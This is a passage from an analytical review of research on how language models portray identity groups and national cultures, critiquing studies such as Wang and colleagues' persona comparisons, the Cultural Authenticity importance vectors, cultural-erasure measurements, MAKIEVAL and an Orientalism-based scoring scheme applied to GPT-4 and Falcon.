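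Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight of the sets and estimated that chatbots wrote 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers. For non-binary people, the estimates were 6 imitations and 2 of their own answers. The researchers kept these texts because they had no reliable way to filter them out. This could distort the nearest-text measures, because a single chatbot-written imitation could be the closest match for dozens of model answers. For men and Millennials, the estimates were higher for members' own answers than for imitations, so the chatbot texts may have hidden some misportrayal as well as exaggerating it.

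The category "impaired vision" included blind, low-vision and colour-blind people. Colour-blindness is far more common than blindness, so many of the members may have been people who sometimes mix up red and green, while models and non-members portrayed someone who cannot see. The category would then be an imposed etic, one that few of the people recruited under it would use for themselves. The line about the border is still a poor portrayal of a blind person, but the score of 18 out of 24 may partly reflect how broad the category was.

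### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the text from which models learn. Most online writing doesn't state who the author is. A blind woman who posts a lentil recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from the post that a blind person wrote it. Text that does contain the words "a blind person" is often written by sighted people. A prompt that names a group therefore tends to elicit what people write about that group.

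This would explain why White people and non-binary people appear in the same table. White Americans rarely mention their race, because they tend to treat it as the norm, but other people do mention it. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. But this is a hypothesis, and the researchers did not count who wrote the text that names each group. It also requires another assumption to explain why Black people are not in the table, since others write about them a lot too. Perhaps Black authors name their own race more often.

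Filtering training text can make the imbalance worse. *From Bias to Positionality* cites research on C4, a large collection of web pages for training models. A filter meant to remove harmful content from C4 also removed text in African American English and text on LGBTQ subjects. When a filter removes members' writing at a higher rate than outsiders' writing about them, the outsiders' share of the remaining text rises.

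If naming the group is the problem, replacing the group label with a member's name might help, because authors' names appear next to what they write. Wang and colleagues tried two names for each of four groups, including Darnell Pierre for a Black man and Emily Miller for a White woman. The names often brought answers for Black men and women closer to members' own texts than the labels did, though not in every case (Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception). They helped less for White men and women.

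However, the label and name prompts also differed in wording. The label prompt began "Speak from the perspective of", while the name prompt used "You are" and instructed the model to speak exactly like the named person. In a separate check, a similar change of wording noticeably altered GPT-3.5's answers, even with the same identity label. Some of that model's improvement may therefore have nothing to do with names. Names also can't help with the identities that had some of the worst results, because no first name or surname indicates that someone is blind or non-binary.

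### Newer models and other cultures

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer models. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as companies train models to predict online text that rarely identifies its authors. They make no claim about other kinds of training, such as training on text labelled with its author's identity.

Related studies suggest that parts of the problem persisted. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that answers from Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas contained more words that set the group apart, and varied less in meaning, than answers from personas of other ethnic groups. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared human and model answers in Bangladesh, using personas defined by religion, gender and politics. The human answers received better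 ratings in every persona category, on qualities including credibility and empathy.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) comes closest to the question of standpoint. It examines whether a model given the persona of an American Democrat or Republican behaves like a real member of that party, including in what it believes the other party thinks of its own. Existing persona methods imitated members only superficially. Long, consistent life stories in the form of interview transcripts worked better, which suggests that a label alone gives a model too little information.

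The imitators in Wang and colleagues' design live in the same country as the people they imitate. Applying the design to national cultures would require choosing which outsiders to recruit. A Malawian imitating a Zambian could draw on years of living in a neighbouring country, while a Dane might know very little about Zambia. A model's answers could easily be closer to Zambians' own answers than to Danes' imitations, but closest to Malawians' imitations. The result would be hard to interpret without a description of the imitators.

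Zambians who answer questions in English on a crowdsourcing site are an unusual sample, but translating answers from Bemba would add the translator's style, which could affect the distances. Identity-coded names would indicate culture less precisely, since someone named Fatima may be Moroccan or Indonesian.

Most people who live in their own country would also find the lived-experience question strange. A Zambian in Lusaka has as little reason to consider what it is like to be Zambian there as a White American has to remark on being White. Much of the English text that uses the word "Zambians" is presumably written for foreigners. If the proposed cause is right, the White result of 23 out of 24 may predict results for national majorities better than the results for American minorities do. This is untested, but a researcher could check it by asking Zambians, outsiders and models to describe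 an ordinary Sunday.

### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues object to persona answers on grounds of both accuracy and who gets to speak. They draw on the philosophers Linda Alcoff and Gayatri Spivak, who wrote about how speaking for others can silence them. In one of their examples, relatives and carers often speak for autistic people and may call for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves have asked for accommodations and less stigma. Another example is research in which blindfolded sighted people stand in for blind people, though they don't move through the world as blind people do.

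Better models might imitate people more accurately, but that would not answer the other part of the objection, which is that the people being imitated have no say. A city council that consulted a perfect simulation of its deaf residents would still have given the residents themselves no chance to change their minds or reject the question.

Qualitative researchers raised both concerns when they tried the technique. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 of them to bring a transcript from one of their own studies and then interview GPT-4 while it played a similar participant. At first, many were surprised by how well its answers matched their participants' answers. Henri (all names are pseudonyms) recognised in them what older people had told him about their lack of control over routines in care homes.

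The differences appeared after several more questions. Elliot, who studies how software manages workers, noticed that the simulated worker, while still speaking as a worker, also made management's case, listing benefits that managers hear about in sales pitches but workers don't necessarily experience. Cameron compared a Latina student from a low-income family with a student whose background she didn't specify, both newly admitted to elite universities. The answers focused on what the Latina student's community lacked and overlooked its strengths, while they described the other student as having resources and a supportive family.

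Human participants also disagreed with the researchers. Daria, one of the researchers, had assumed that driving apps gave drivers little information, but some drivers told her they had all the information they needed. GPT-4 rarely challenged a question's premise unless prompted to. Nikita, who studies activism, objected to the whole exercise because trans participants want a person to listen to them: "I wanna talk, I wanna be heard."

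Kapania and colleagues apply the emic/etic distinction to the researchers themselves. An outsider may not notice a stereotype in a simulated answer because they lack the experience to compare it with. Members are better able to notice one, but some found the answers unpleasant. One of them, Laila, called an answer that claimed experiences like her own "creepy and disingenuous".

These interviews show how a simulation can fail, but not how often. The researchers knew they were talking to a machine, and some worried that it would devalue their profession. A blind comparison, in which they tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones, would have been a harder test. Several thought simulated participants could be of some use for trying out interview questions, and one suggested simulating hate groups that are unsafe to meet. Wang and colleagues also accept simulation for pilot studies and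 for cases where taking part could distress people, and their objection is weakest for annotation tasks.

### A view from everywhere

One reply is that a model is not an outsider in the way a relative or a blindfolded researcher is. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that a model draws on descriptions of many identities "without personally inhabiting any one of them". It has no inherited wealth, citizenship or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. A human who speaks for others brings a personal position and interests. A model might therefore offer a "view from everywhere", which Neuman hopes could help people reason about justice.

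This reply works only if a prompt that names an identity brings out the members' view at least as readily as the outsiders'. Wang and colleagues' results count against that for several groups, at least in the 2023 models. Persona answers also vary too little. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term "das Man", the impersonal "one" in "one says". On this view, a model may contain many perspectives, but when given a persona it gives the opinion most commonly associated with the group, with much less disagreement than the real group has.

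Neuman concedes that marginalised groups may appear in the training text through outsiders' descriptions, and that a model playing a poor woman does not risk eviction. He distinguishes between copying a group's vocabulary, matching its average opinions, and reproducing how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree with one another. He thinks only the last would justify treating personas as serious simulations. Even then, he says, it would be "technocratic ventriloquism" to replace consultation with simulation.

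*From Bias to Positionality* replies to Neuman. Its central term, positionality, means the social and historical position from which someone knows and speaks, and comes from feminist theories of knowledge. Even if the world's texts contained every human perspective, the selection of text, the raters and the company's rules would still give a model a particular position. The paper calls the supposed everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". The effects of earlier stages in a model's development can also persist through later ones, as when its usual character remains under a persona.

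Neuman's argument is about a model's default judgements, which he admits may only repeat the views of educated, English-language institutions, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The more useful point in *From Bias to Positionality* is that standpoint theories grew out of the experience of people whom others believed too little, such as Black women, while readers tend to believe language models too much, partly because the text sounds neutral. Readers can easily discount a sighted person's guess about blindness if they know who made it, but this is much harder when a model gives the guess as a fluent first-person answer.

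The authors acknowledge the objection that marginalised people developed the term to defend their own knowledge, so it should not be applied to corporate software. They also accept that a model cannot own a position or answer for it. They keep the term as a diagnostic tool, which seems reasonable, but researchers still need a way to measure the position. If the training text, the company's rules and the current conversation all contribute, the same model may write from different positions from one conversation to the next.

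Neuman's reply does not overcome either part of the objection. Evidence suggests that models have easier access to outsiders' views of some groups, and a model's lack of identity is no reason to skip asking the people concerned. But the objection is to replacing people with models, and someone who asks a model what blind commuters find difficult and then talks to some of them isn't silencing anyone.

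### Members writing with a model's help

A model can also affect what members write about themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

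The first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these. None of the 24 who wrote without suggestions chose sushi. The 36 who had suggestions chose it in three essays. Christmas rose only slightly, from 12.5% without suggestions to 13.9% with them.

The descriptions changed more than the choices. In one essay written without AI, a participant makes chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eats it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The AI-assisted essay it is compared with praises biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice, which someone outside the culture could also write. Both participants are Indian and write as "I", but the AI-assisted essay combines an insider's voice with an outsider's choice of content. Agarwal and colleagues call this describing one's own culture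 through a "Western gaze". Their comparison of two essays on Diwali is less clear. They say the AI-assisted essays left out details such as firecrackers, but their own AI-assisted example mentions fireworks, oil lamps and painting the house.

The researchers measured the change by comparing embeddings of the essays. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program that guessed the writer's country from the embedding was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the emails, which contain no dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so little of the difference between the two groups' emails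 remained.

Some of this convergence is unsurprising, because GPT-4o supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. To find out which group's style moved more towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. The suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' unassisted style more than the reverse, but both effects were small. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the essays came from 118 people. The fall in accuracy on the emails is better evidence that style changed as well as subject matter.

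The experiment also shows a difficulty in repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison today. In-group portrayals are supposed to show how members of a group write when they answer as themselves. If participants write in a browser that completes their sentences, a language model will have written part of the human text that researchers compare with model output.

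## What people value in their own culture compared with what models mention

Wang and colleagues compared whole texts, so their method could not separate voice, choice of content and explanatory frame. Researchers can study choice of content alone by asking people what matters most in their culture and counting how often models mention the same things. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues did this for nine countries in *Cultural Authenticity* (2026). They concluded that three leading models misrepresent people's priorities in almost the same way and may describe cultures as a tourist would. But their counting method could produce most of the similarity between the models' errors regardless of the models' knowledge. Residents also named landmarks more than anything else.

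### Importance and representation vectors

The human answers come from *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, an online survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries by van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026). In one open question, they asked people which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they consider most important when they think about their culture. The later study uses the answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each of these into one or more of 11 facets, such as cuisine, customs, sports, and architecture and physical spaces, or into "other".

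A country's Cultural Importance Vector lists the share of labels that went to each facet. Brazil's is 32% architecture, 18% customs, 12% values and beliefs, 11% cuisine, and so on down to 0% fashion. Architecture was the largest facet in every country, averaging 45%.

For the models, the researchers used 85 prompt templates, such as "Describe Brazil", and ran each one five times. This gave 425 answers per country from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked every facet that an answer mentioned. If **x**ᵢ is the resulting list of ones and zeros for answer *i*, a model's Cultural Representation Vector is

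$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{x}_i}{\text{total number of facet mentions}}$$

Suppose one answer mentions cuisine, architecture and customs, and another mentions cuisine and sports. Cuisine gets two of the five mentions, so its share is 0.4, and architecture, customs and sports get 0.2 each. An answer with three paragraphs about cuisine counts the same as one that mentions it once.

The main measure of similarity between the human vector **v** and the model's vector is cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 minus the cosine distance that Wang and colleagues used, and it is 1 when both vectors give every facet the same relative weight.

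The researchers also used Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's average before comparing them, and mean squared error for individual facets.

GPT-4o came closest to residents' priorities in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini came closest in the other six countries. Claude scored lowest in all nine. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' priorities less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that such models are better calibrated to cultures similar to American culture. But a trend across nine countries is fragile, and the United States isn't one of the nine, although 498 people there took the survey.

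To find out whether the models make the same errors, the researchers subtracted the human vectors from each model's vectors. This gave 99 errors per model, one for each facet in each country. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.968 and 0.977. The researchers infer that the models share a bias from their training data, and warn that switching from one model to another would hardly help.

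### The tourist gaze

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues interpret the errors using the "tourist gaze", a concept from the British sociologist John Urry. In *The Tourist Gaze*, Urry and Larsen (2011) argue that everyone's way of looking is learned. Just as doctors learn what to look for in a patient, tourists learn what to look for in a place, partly from professionals who shape their expectations. A first-time visitor to Paris, for example, has already seen many photographs of the Eiffel Tower and knows to look at it rather than at the pharmacy across the road.

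On this interpretation, models focus on what is exotic or easy to consume and miss ordinary social norms because they learned about cultures from web text that favours outsiders' perspectives. The paper also borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the "front stage", where people perform for an audience, and the "back stage", where they do not, and argues that models describe only the front stage.

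The results fit this interpretation poorly. Tourists focus on a few famous things, whereas the paper describes the models' answers as "encyclopedic", with every facet covered, so an encyclopedia editor might be a better comparison. It was the residents who gave nearly half their weight to the facet that contains the landmarks.

### What a model that knew nothing would score

If a model's answers are long enough to mention every facet, its vector is flat, with a share of 1/*n* for each of *n* facets. Because the human shares add up to 1, the dot product of the two vectors is 1/*n*. The flat vector's length is 1/√*n*, so the cosine similarity is

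$$S_C = \frac{1/n}{(1/\sqrt{n}) \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n} \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

This score depends only on the human answers. The paper does not calculate it, but it publishes the human shares needed to do so, in 12 rows (the 11 facets and "other"). Brazil's vector of shares has a length of 0.417, which gives a cosine of 0.69. Japan's has a length of 0.582, which gives 0.50.

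| Country | Architecture's share of human answers | Cosine with a flat vector |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 32% | 0.69 |
| France | 36% | 0.67 |
| Germany | 40% | 0.63 |
| South Korea | 44% | 0.58 |
| India | 48% | 0.54 |
| Indonesia | 48% | 0.54 |
| Italy | 50% | 0.54 |
| Mexico | 53% | 0.51 |
| Japan | 56% | 0.50 |

(Without "other", Brazil's cosine is 0.71 and Japan's is still 0.50.)

A model that had no information about any of these countries, but mentioned every facet each time, would therefore score much higher for Brazil than for Japan, only because the Brazilian answers are spread more evenly over the facets. The flat vector also averages 0.61 for the five European and Latin American countries and 0.54 for the four Asian ones, so some of the decline with distance from the United States could come from the human answers. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini showed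 no decline, and GPT-4o and Claude also showed one in Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat vector, so that part of the trend must come from differences in how often the models mentioned each facet.

Flat vectors would also make the models' errors identical, since each error would be 1/*n* minus the same human share. In Japan, for instance, every model would fall about 47 percentage points short on architecture. The vectors don't even have to be perfectly flat. Suppose each model's shares vary at random around the flat value, independently of the other models and of the human answers. The expected correlation between two models' errors is then

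$$r = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where σₕ is the standard deviation of the human shares and σₘ that of the models' shares. The published human shares have a standard deviation of about 12.2 points. If the models' shares had one of 2.1 points, *r* would be 0.97. So three models with no preferences in common could produce the paper's most striking number, because the researchers subtracted the same human vector from each of them.

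The paper shows the models' vectors only as radar charts for three countries, without giving the numbers. The researchers write that the models "over-index equally on all dimensions" compared with people. This cannot be literally true, because both sets of shares add up to 1, but a nearly flat vector would look that way on these charts. The researchers scaled each chart to its own largest value, so a human chart shows mainly a spike towards architecture, while a nearly flat vector fills the whole circle.

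Some evidence suggests the vectors aren't completely flat. The paper names performance and art, cuisine, and values among the facets that models weigh badly. A flat vector would give each about 8%, which is only slightly above the human averages of 6% to 7% and would produce small errors. The models therefore probably mentioned these three more often than facets such as sports. The models may also share some real preferences. When the researchers compared errors across countries one facet at a time, the correlations still averaged 0.82. Correlating the models' vectors directly, without subtracting the human answers, would be a better test.

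Even without flat vectors, the scoring makes it almost impossible for a model to match the residents. Each answer can count towards architecture only once, so if answers mention *k* facets on average, architecture's share can't exceed 1/*k*. To reach the residents' 45%, a model's answers could mention no more than about two facets on average. The prompts made that unlikely, because at least 16 of the 85 templates contain the word "everything", as in "Tell me everything you know about Brazil", and about four in five ask about the country in general rather than its culture.

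The survey answers were labelled in nearly the opposite way. The printed instructions told the labeller to choose the "ONE category" that best described an answer, from a list with architecture at the top. The paper's examples show some answers with three or four labels, but its percentages fit the one-label rule exactly. Brazil's 31.68% for architecture is 147 of its 464 respondents, and in all nine countries the facet counts add up to the number of respondents. Under this rule, one Japanese respondent's answer counts towards a single facet, although it lists shrines, temples, the Obon festival, visits to family graves and New Year visits to shrines.

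People therefore show clear priorities while models mention everything partly because the two were given different instructions. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers by hand and found the labels 97% accurate, but this check would not have revealed the problem, because a label that fits one part of a mixed answer still counts as accurate. Researchers could compare people and models more fairly by asking the models the same question as the residents, limiting them to a sentence or two, and labelling both sets of answers in the same way.

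### Residents who name the beret

Some survey respondents described their own culture with answers a tour guide could have given. One French respondent wrote "La baguette, le béret et les escargots". Another listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, striped sailor tops, moustaches for men, and a way of talking with lots of gestures and complaining. The second respondent may well have been joking, but both answers are part of the human standard. An Italian named the Colosseum and Vesuvius, a German the Berlin Wall, and a South Korean the 63 Building, a skyscraper in Seoul.

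The survey question encouraged respondents to name objects, since "artifacts" comes first on its list. Respondents also knew that the survey was about culture and generative AI, so some may have named what they would want a foreign company's program to get right. They would then have been describing their country to an outsider, like the American family writing a note for an exchange student. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have given answers they considered socially acceptable. Residents also learn their country's symbols at school and from advertisements, much as visitors learn them from posters.

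The results differed when the same survey asked respondents to choose the three most important of 19 social identities. Religion or tradition was among the choices of 48% of respondents, and family was among those of 39%. In Italy, 60% chose education, more than any other identity, although the labeller put half of the Italian answers to the open question under architecture. The Italian word *cultura* can also mean learning, which may partly explain this. None of the 11 facets is about family, and the list of identities did not include landmarks, so neither question gives a neutral measure of what matters.

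The sample also limits the importance vectors. In the survey's published age table, two thirds of Indonesian respondents are between 35 and 44, and 80% of Japanese respondents are under 35. The vectors appear to weight all respondents equally, without correcting for age. A national average also hides disagreement within each country.

A larger problem is that people who call something important do not necessarily want descriptions of their country to be full of it. A text about Japan in which 56% of the facet mentions were of architecture would match the human vector on that facet but read like a guidebook. A model trained to do well on this test would probably write more about temples and less about everyday norms, even though the test was meant to encourage writing about those norms.

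Members of a culture who repeat a stereotype aren't necessarily wrong about themselves. Many French people do buy baguettes, and a French person may be fond of the stereotype. The insider standpoint would show in the details they add. For example, "The baguette is a symbol of French identity" could come from anyone, but "The bakery's closed on Mondays, so we buy two on Sunday and freeze one" suggests someone who lives there. Both of these invented sentences count as cuisine. Some survey answers contain such details. A German mentioned the Christmas lights at home, painting Easter eggs and a funfair that comes to Hamburg three times a year, and one Brazilian wrote only "accents". Reducing these answers to facets discards much of what makes them sound as if they came from insiders.

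### Cultural erasure

Researchers can also study choice of content by looking for cultures that models leave out or reduce to one theme. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "cultural erasure" from media studies. They distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where only a one-dimensional version appears.

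To measure simplification, they had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, describe 50 cities. Five prompts with ten answers each gave 50 descriptions per city and 2,500 in total. Three raters, from a group of 11 people recruited in India, marked the themes in each description, and a theme counted if at least two of the three had marked it. (The five prompts later became the starting point for the 85 templates in *Cultural Authenticity*, with countries in place of cities.)

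Eight of the ten cities with the highest scores for culture were in the West, and nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed for the economy, where seven of the ten highest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. Qadri and colleagues connect this to what the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story", here one that highlights Europe's cultural strengths and reduces Africa to economic development.

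Raters found mentions of the economy in 20.0% of PaLM's descriptions of African cities, more than for any other continent, but they found mentions of culture in 21.4%. The attention to the economy was therefore unusual only in comparison with other continents. However, one in five prompts asked about culture outright, so the 21.4% may mean that PaLM seldom mentioned culture unless asked.

The themes also reflect an outsider's categories. The study defines culture with the examples "art, architecture, museums, language", which favours cities known for their museums. The economic theme covers business, growth and poverty, so mentions of a busy stock exchange and of a slum both count towards it. Residents of Lagos might well be happy to see their city described as a commercial centre. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have lacked the knowledge to judge such varied places.

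To test for omission, they asked applications built on the newer PaLM 2 for travel advice, with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They tested seven interests on four types of application, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 280 answers. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of the answers and Western European cities in 41%. Eight of the world's 22 regions, including West, East and Central Africa, never appeared.

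The regions that did appear were often represented by a single city. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe, and Paris for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. Southern Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and about two thirds of its mentions were of Varanasi, a Hindu holy city.

"Tourist gaze" is a literal description here because the user is a tourist. An outsider's choice of content is appropriate for travel advice, so these answers are weak evidence of whether a model can take an insider's standpoint. No single answer could cover 22 regions, so the evidence of bias is that the same places are missing from answer after answer. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The design still has an advantage over asking for everything a model knows, because a request for one city forces the model to choose and so shows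 which places it prioritizes.

### How specific the descriptions are

A model writing a short text about daily life also has to choose what to mention. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models for about 50 words on situations such as a person from Turkey having dinner. Some prompts replaced the country with a common local name, such as Juan for Spain, and others gave neither a country nor a name. The study covers seven models, 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Each model answered each prompt 500 times.

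GPT-4o-mini extracted the items that each text mentioned, and a program matched them to Wikidata, a public database that gives each item one code across languages. The codes let the researchers compare a Turkish text with an English one without translating either. Four measures summarise the items:

- Granularity is the average level of detail. In the food texts, the categories run from a class of ingredient ("vegetables") to an ingredient ("onion"), a type of dish ("stir-fry") and a particular dish ("Kung Pao chicken").
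- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Culture specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- Culture consensus compares the items *Q* that a model mentions in two languages, *A* and *B*:

$$\text{Consensus}(A,B) = \frac{|Q_A \cap Q_B|}{|Q_A \cup Q_B|}$$

Suppose a model's English texts about China mention rice, dumplings and Kung Pao chicken, and its Chinese texts mention rice, dumplings, hotpot and congee. Two of the five distinct items appear in both sets, so the consensus is 0.4.

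The level of detail depended mostly on the language of the prompt and hardly at all on the country. When the prompt was in Turkish, a model generally described dinner in Turkey and dinner in Japan in equal detail, whereas someone from Ankara could probably describe dinner in Turkey in more detail. The level of detail therefore seems to come from how a model writes in a language, not from greater familiarity with one culture.

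The models tended to do better on the four measures in English, just as they matched survey answers best when Rigouts Terryn and Bulté named a nationality in English. The researchers also tried Hausa and Yoruba but dropped them because the open models' texts were often unrelated to the prompts. As a result, the study includes descriptions of Nigeria only in English or in the languages of other cultures.

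The diversity measure can reveal repetition that facet counts miss. If all 500 texts about a reader in one country named the same novel, "books" would be present in every text, but the diversity score would be only 1. A real group of readers would surely name more than one or two books, so low diversity is good evidence that a model is relying on a stereotype.

High granularity and specificity scores are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues assume that people describing daily life in their own region give more detail and mention more local things, but they did not collect human texts to check this. Guidebooks also name particular dishes, especially local ones. A realistic description of an Italian eating sushi, or of an American ordering pizza, which Wikidata might trace to Italy, would lower the specificity score. A Turkish woman describing her dinner might write only that she finished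 what her mother had sent home with her, which would add nothing to the granularity score.

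## Explanations that treat the West as the norm: the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score

Two articles can cover the same strike in Amman, with one attributing it to tribal loyalties and the other to bread prices. A list of their topics would miss this difference in explanatory frame. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, tried to measure such frames with the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score (MECSS), a scoring scheme based on Edward Said's *Orientalism*. The scale runs from 0 to 3 and, despite the name, higher scores are worse. GPT-4 averaged 1.73, and Falcon3-7B, a much smaller model from Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.18. The idea is valuable because few other instruments measure explanations, but nothing yet shows that the score can distinguish an outsider's text from one by somebody who lives in the region.

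### Said's argument and an objection to it

Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) opens with a French journalist in Beirut during the civil war of 1975–76. Looking at the ruined centre, he regretted the loss of the Orient of Chateaubriand and Nerval, two nineteenth-century French writers. Said argued that the journalist mourned a European picture of the place while the people living there were suffering.

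Said, a literary scholar who grew up in Palestine and Egypt, argued that Western scholars, novelists and officials had long described the "Orient" as a single, unchanging thing that could not speak for itself. He connected these descriptions to British and French rule. In Shahid's summary, writers didn't have to be prejudiced to describe it this way, because the pattern was already in their categories and vocabulary.

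The Syrian philosopher Sadik Jalal al-'Azm accepted much of Said's argument. But in *Orientalism and orientalism in reverse* (1981), he objected that Said traces Orientalism back through Dante to Homer, as if the European mind had always been bent on distorting other cultures. That gives East and West the fixed natures that Said wanted to deny them. Al-'Azm thought Orientalism was a product of modern European expansion, and that its claim to ancient roots was meant to make it look respectable.

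In *Orientalism Reconsidered* (1985), Said rejected his critics' charge that he was ahistorical as "more weighty in assertion than it is in proof". He described the line between Orient and Occident as made by people, changeable, and not simply fictional, and said he now refused to use either label. This clarifies his view of the labels but doesn't explain why a history of something modern should begin with Homer.

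### Seven dimensions

Shahid turned Said's argument into seven dimensions. Each dimension scores 0 if its pattern is absent, 1 if it is isolated, 2 if it recurs and 3 if it organises the whole response. The MECSS is the average of the seven scores. In the table, the invented sentences in the middle column would tend to raise the score, and those in the right column would not.

| Dimension | Raises the score | Does not raise it |
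|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | "Arab culture discourages women from working." | "Few women in the village have jobs, but most of their daughters in Amman do." |
| Agency gap | "Social media brought protest to Egypt." | "Egyptian students and textile workers organised protests." |
| Epistemic center | "A state becomes modern when it separates religion from politics." | "In one European tradition, a state becomes modern when it separates religion from politics." |
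| Intelligibility asymmetry | "Sectarian hatred paralyses Beirut, and partisan gridlock paralyses Washington." | "In both Beirut and Washington, a minority can block decisions." |
| Temporal asymmetry | "By letting women drive, Saudi Arabia is catching up with the modern world." | "Saudi women won the right to drive in 2018, after decades of campaigning." |
| Exoticization | "Cairo is a timeless city of spices and secrets." | "Cairo's spice sellers complain about the parking." |
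| Legitimacy and authority | "A strongman clings to power with the help of tribal elders." | "Many families take land disputes to tribal elders because the courts are slow." |

Exoticization resembles the tourist gaze. Epistemic center, intelligibility asymmetry and temporal asymmetry bear most directly on standpoint.

Epistemic center concerns whose frameworks a text treats as neutral. Shahid objects to presenting Western frameworks as neutral analysis, not to using them. The table's two sentences about the modern state use the same theory, but only the second places it in a tradition. A text would also score badly if it called Max Weber's ideas "sociology" and those of Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century historian from Tunis, "an Islamic perspective". It is hard to know how much labelling is enough. Writers on Jordan's economy don't explain where the concept of inflation comes from, and readers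 wouldn't want them to.

Intelligibility asymmetry means explaining some societies' conflicts by culture and others' by institutions. Cultural explanations are a fault only when the model applies them to one side. To detect this, a scorer needs to see how the model explains comparable events in the Middle East and the West. Every conversation received a score on this dimension, but only 35 of Shahid's 140 prompts were designed as parallel comparisons. If a conversation concerns only Lebanon, the scorer has to guess how the model would have explained a similar event in Washington. Shahid defines a separate index for differences between the two halves of a comparison, but reports no results for it.

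Temporal asymmetry means describing some people as if they lived in an earlier time than others. The idea comes from the anthropologist Johannes Fabian, who criticised colleagues for writing about living people as if they belonged to the past. Phrases such as "not yet ready for" and "stages of development" are typical signs. A text has this fault if it treats a difference between countries, such as a lower literacy rate, as a stage on a single path that ends with the West. Reporting the difference is not itself a fault. Some of the InsideOut interviewers came close to temporal asymmetry when they asked Pakistanis how their traditions were coping with modern life.

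### Scores for GPT-4 and Falcon

Shahid wrote 20 prompts in each of seven categories, such as threat and security, or power and authority. Each prompt began a four-turn conversation in English. The three follow-up questions covered the institutions behind the first answer, who has the authority to interpret them, and the values the answer assumed. Running all 140 prompts on two models gave 280 conversations and 1,120 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored every conversation.

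| Dimension | GPT-4 | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Agency gap | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Epistemic center | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Intelligibility asymmetry | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| Temporal asymmetry | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exoticization | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| **MECSS** | **1.73** | **2.18** |

Falcon scored higher on 104 of the 140 prompts and GPT-4 on 21, and they nearly tied on the other 15. The models differed most on agency, where Falcon received the maximum score in 78 conversations and GPT-4 in three.

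The two models barely differed on epistemic center, where both received the maximum score in more than half of their conversations. Shahid considers this the study's most reliable finding, because a difference in model size can't explain a similarity. The rubric or the questions could explain it, though. Anyone who answers questions in English about institutions, authority and underlying values will probably use the vocabulary of Western social science. If almost every such answer scores 2 or 3, the dimension reveals little about these two models in particular.

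### Disclaimers followed by generalization

GPT-4 often opened with a disclaimer that the Middle East is enormously diverse, then analysed "Middle Eastern societies" as a unit. Shahid calls this "Said-washing". Claude flagged it in 123 of GPT-4's 140 conversations (87.9%) and 88 of Falcon's 140 (62.9%). FRANZ's label for generalizing language could identify the generalization but not its conflict with the disclaimer.

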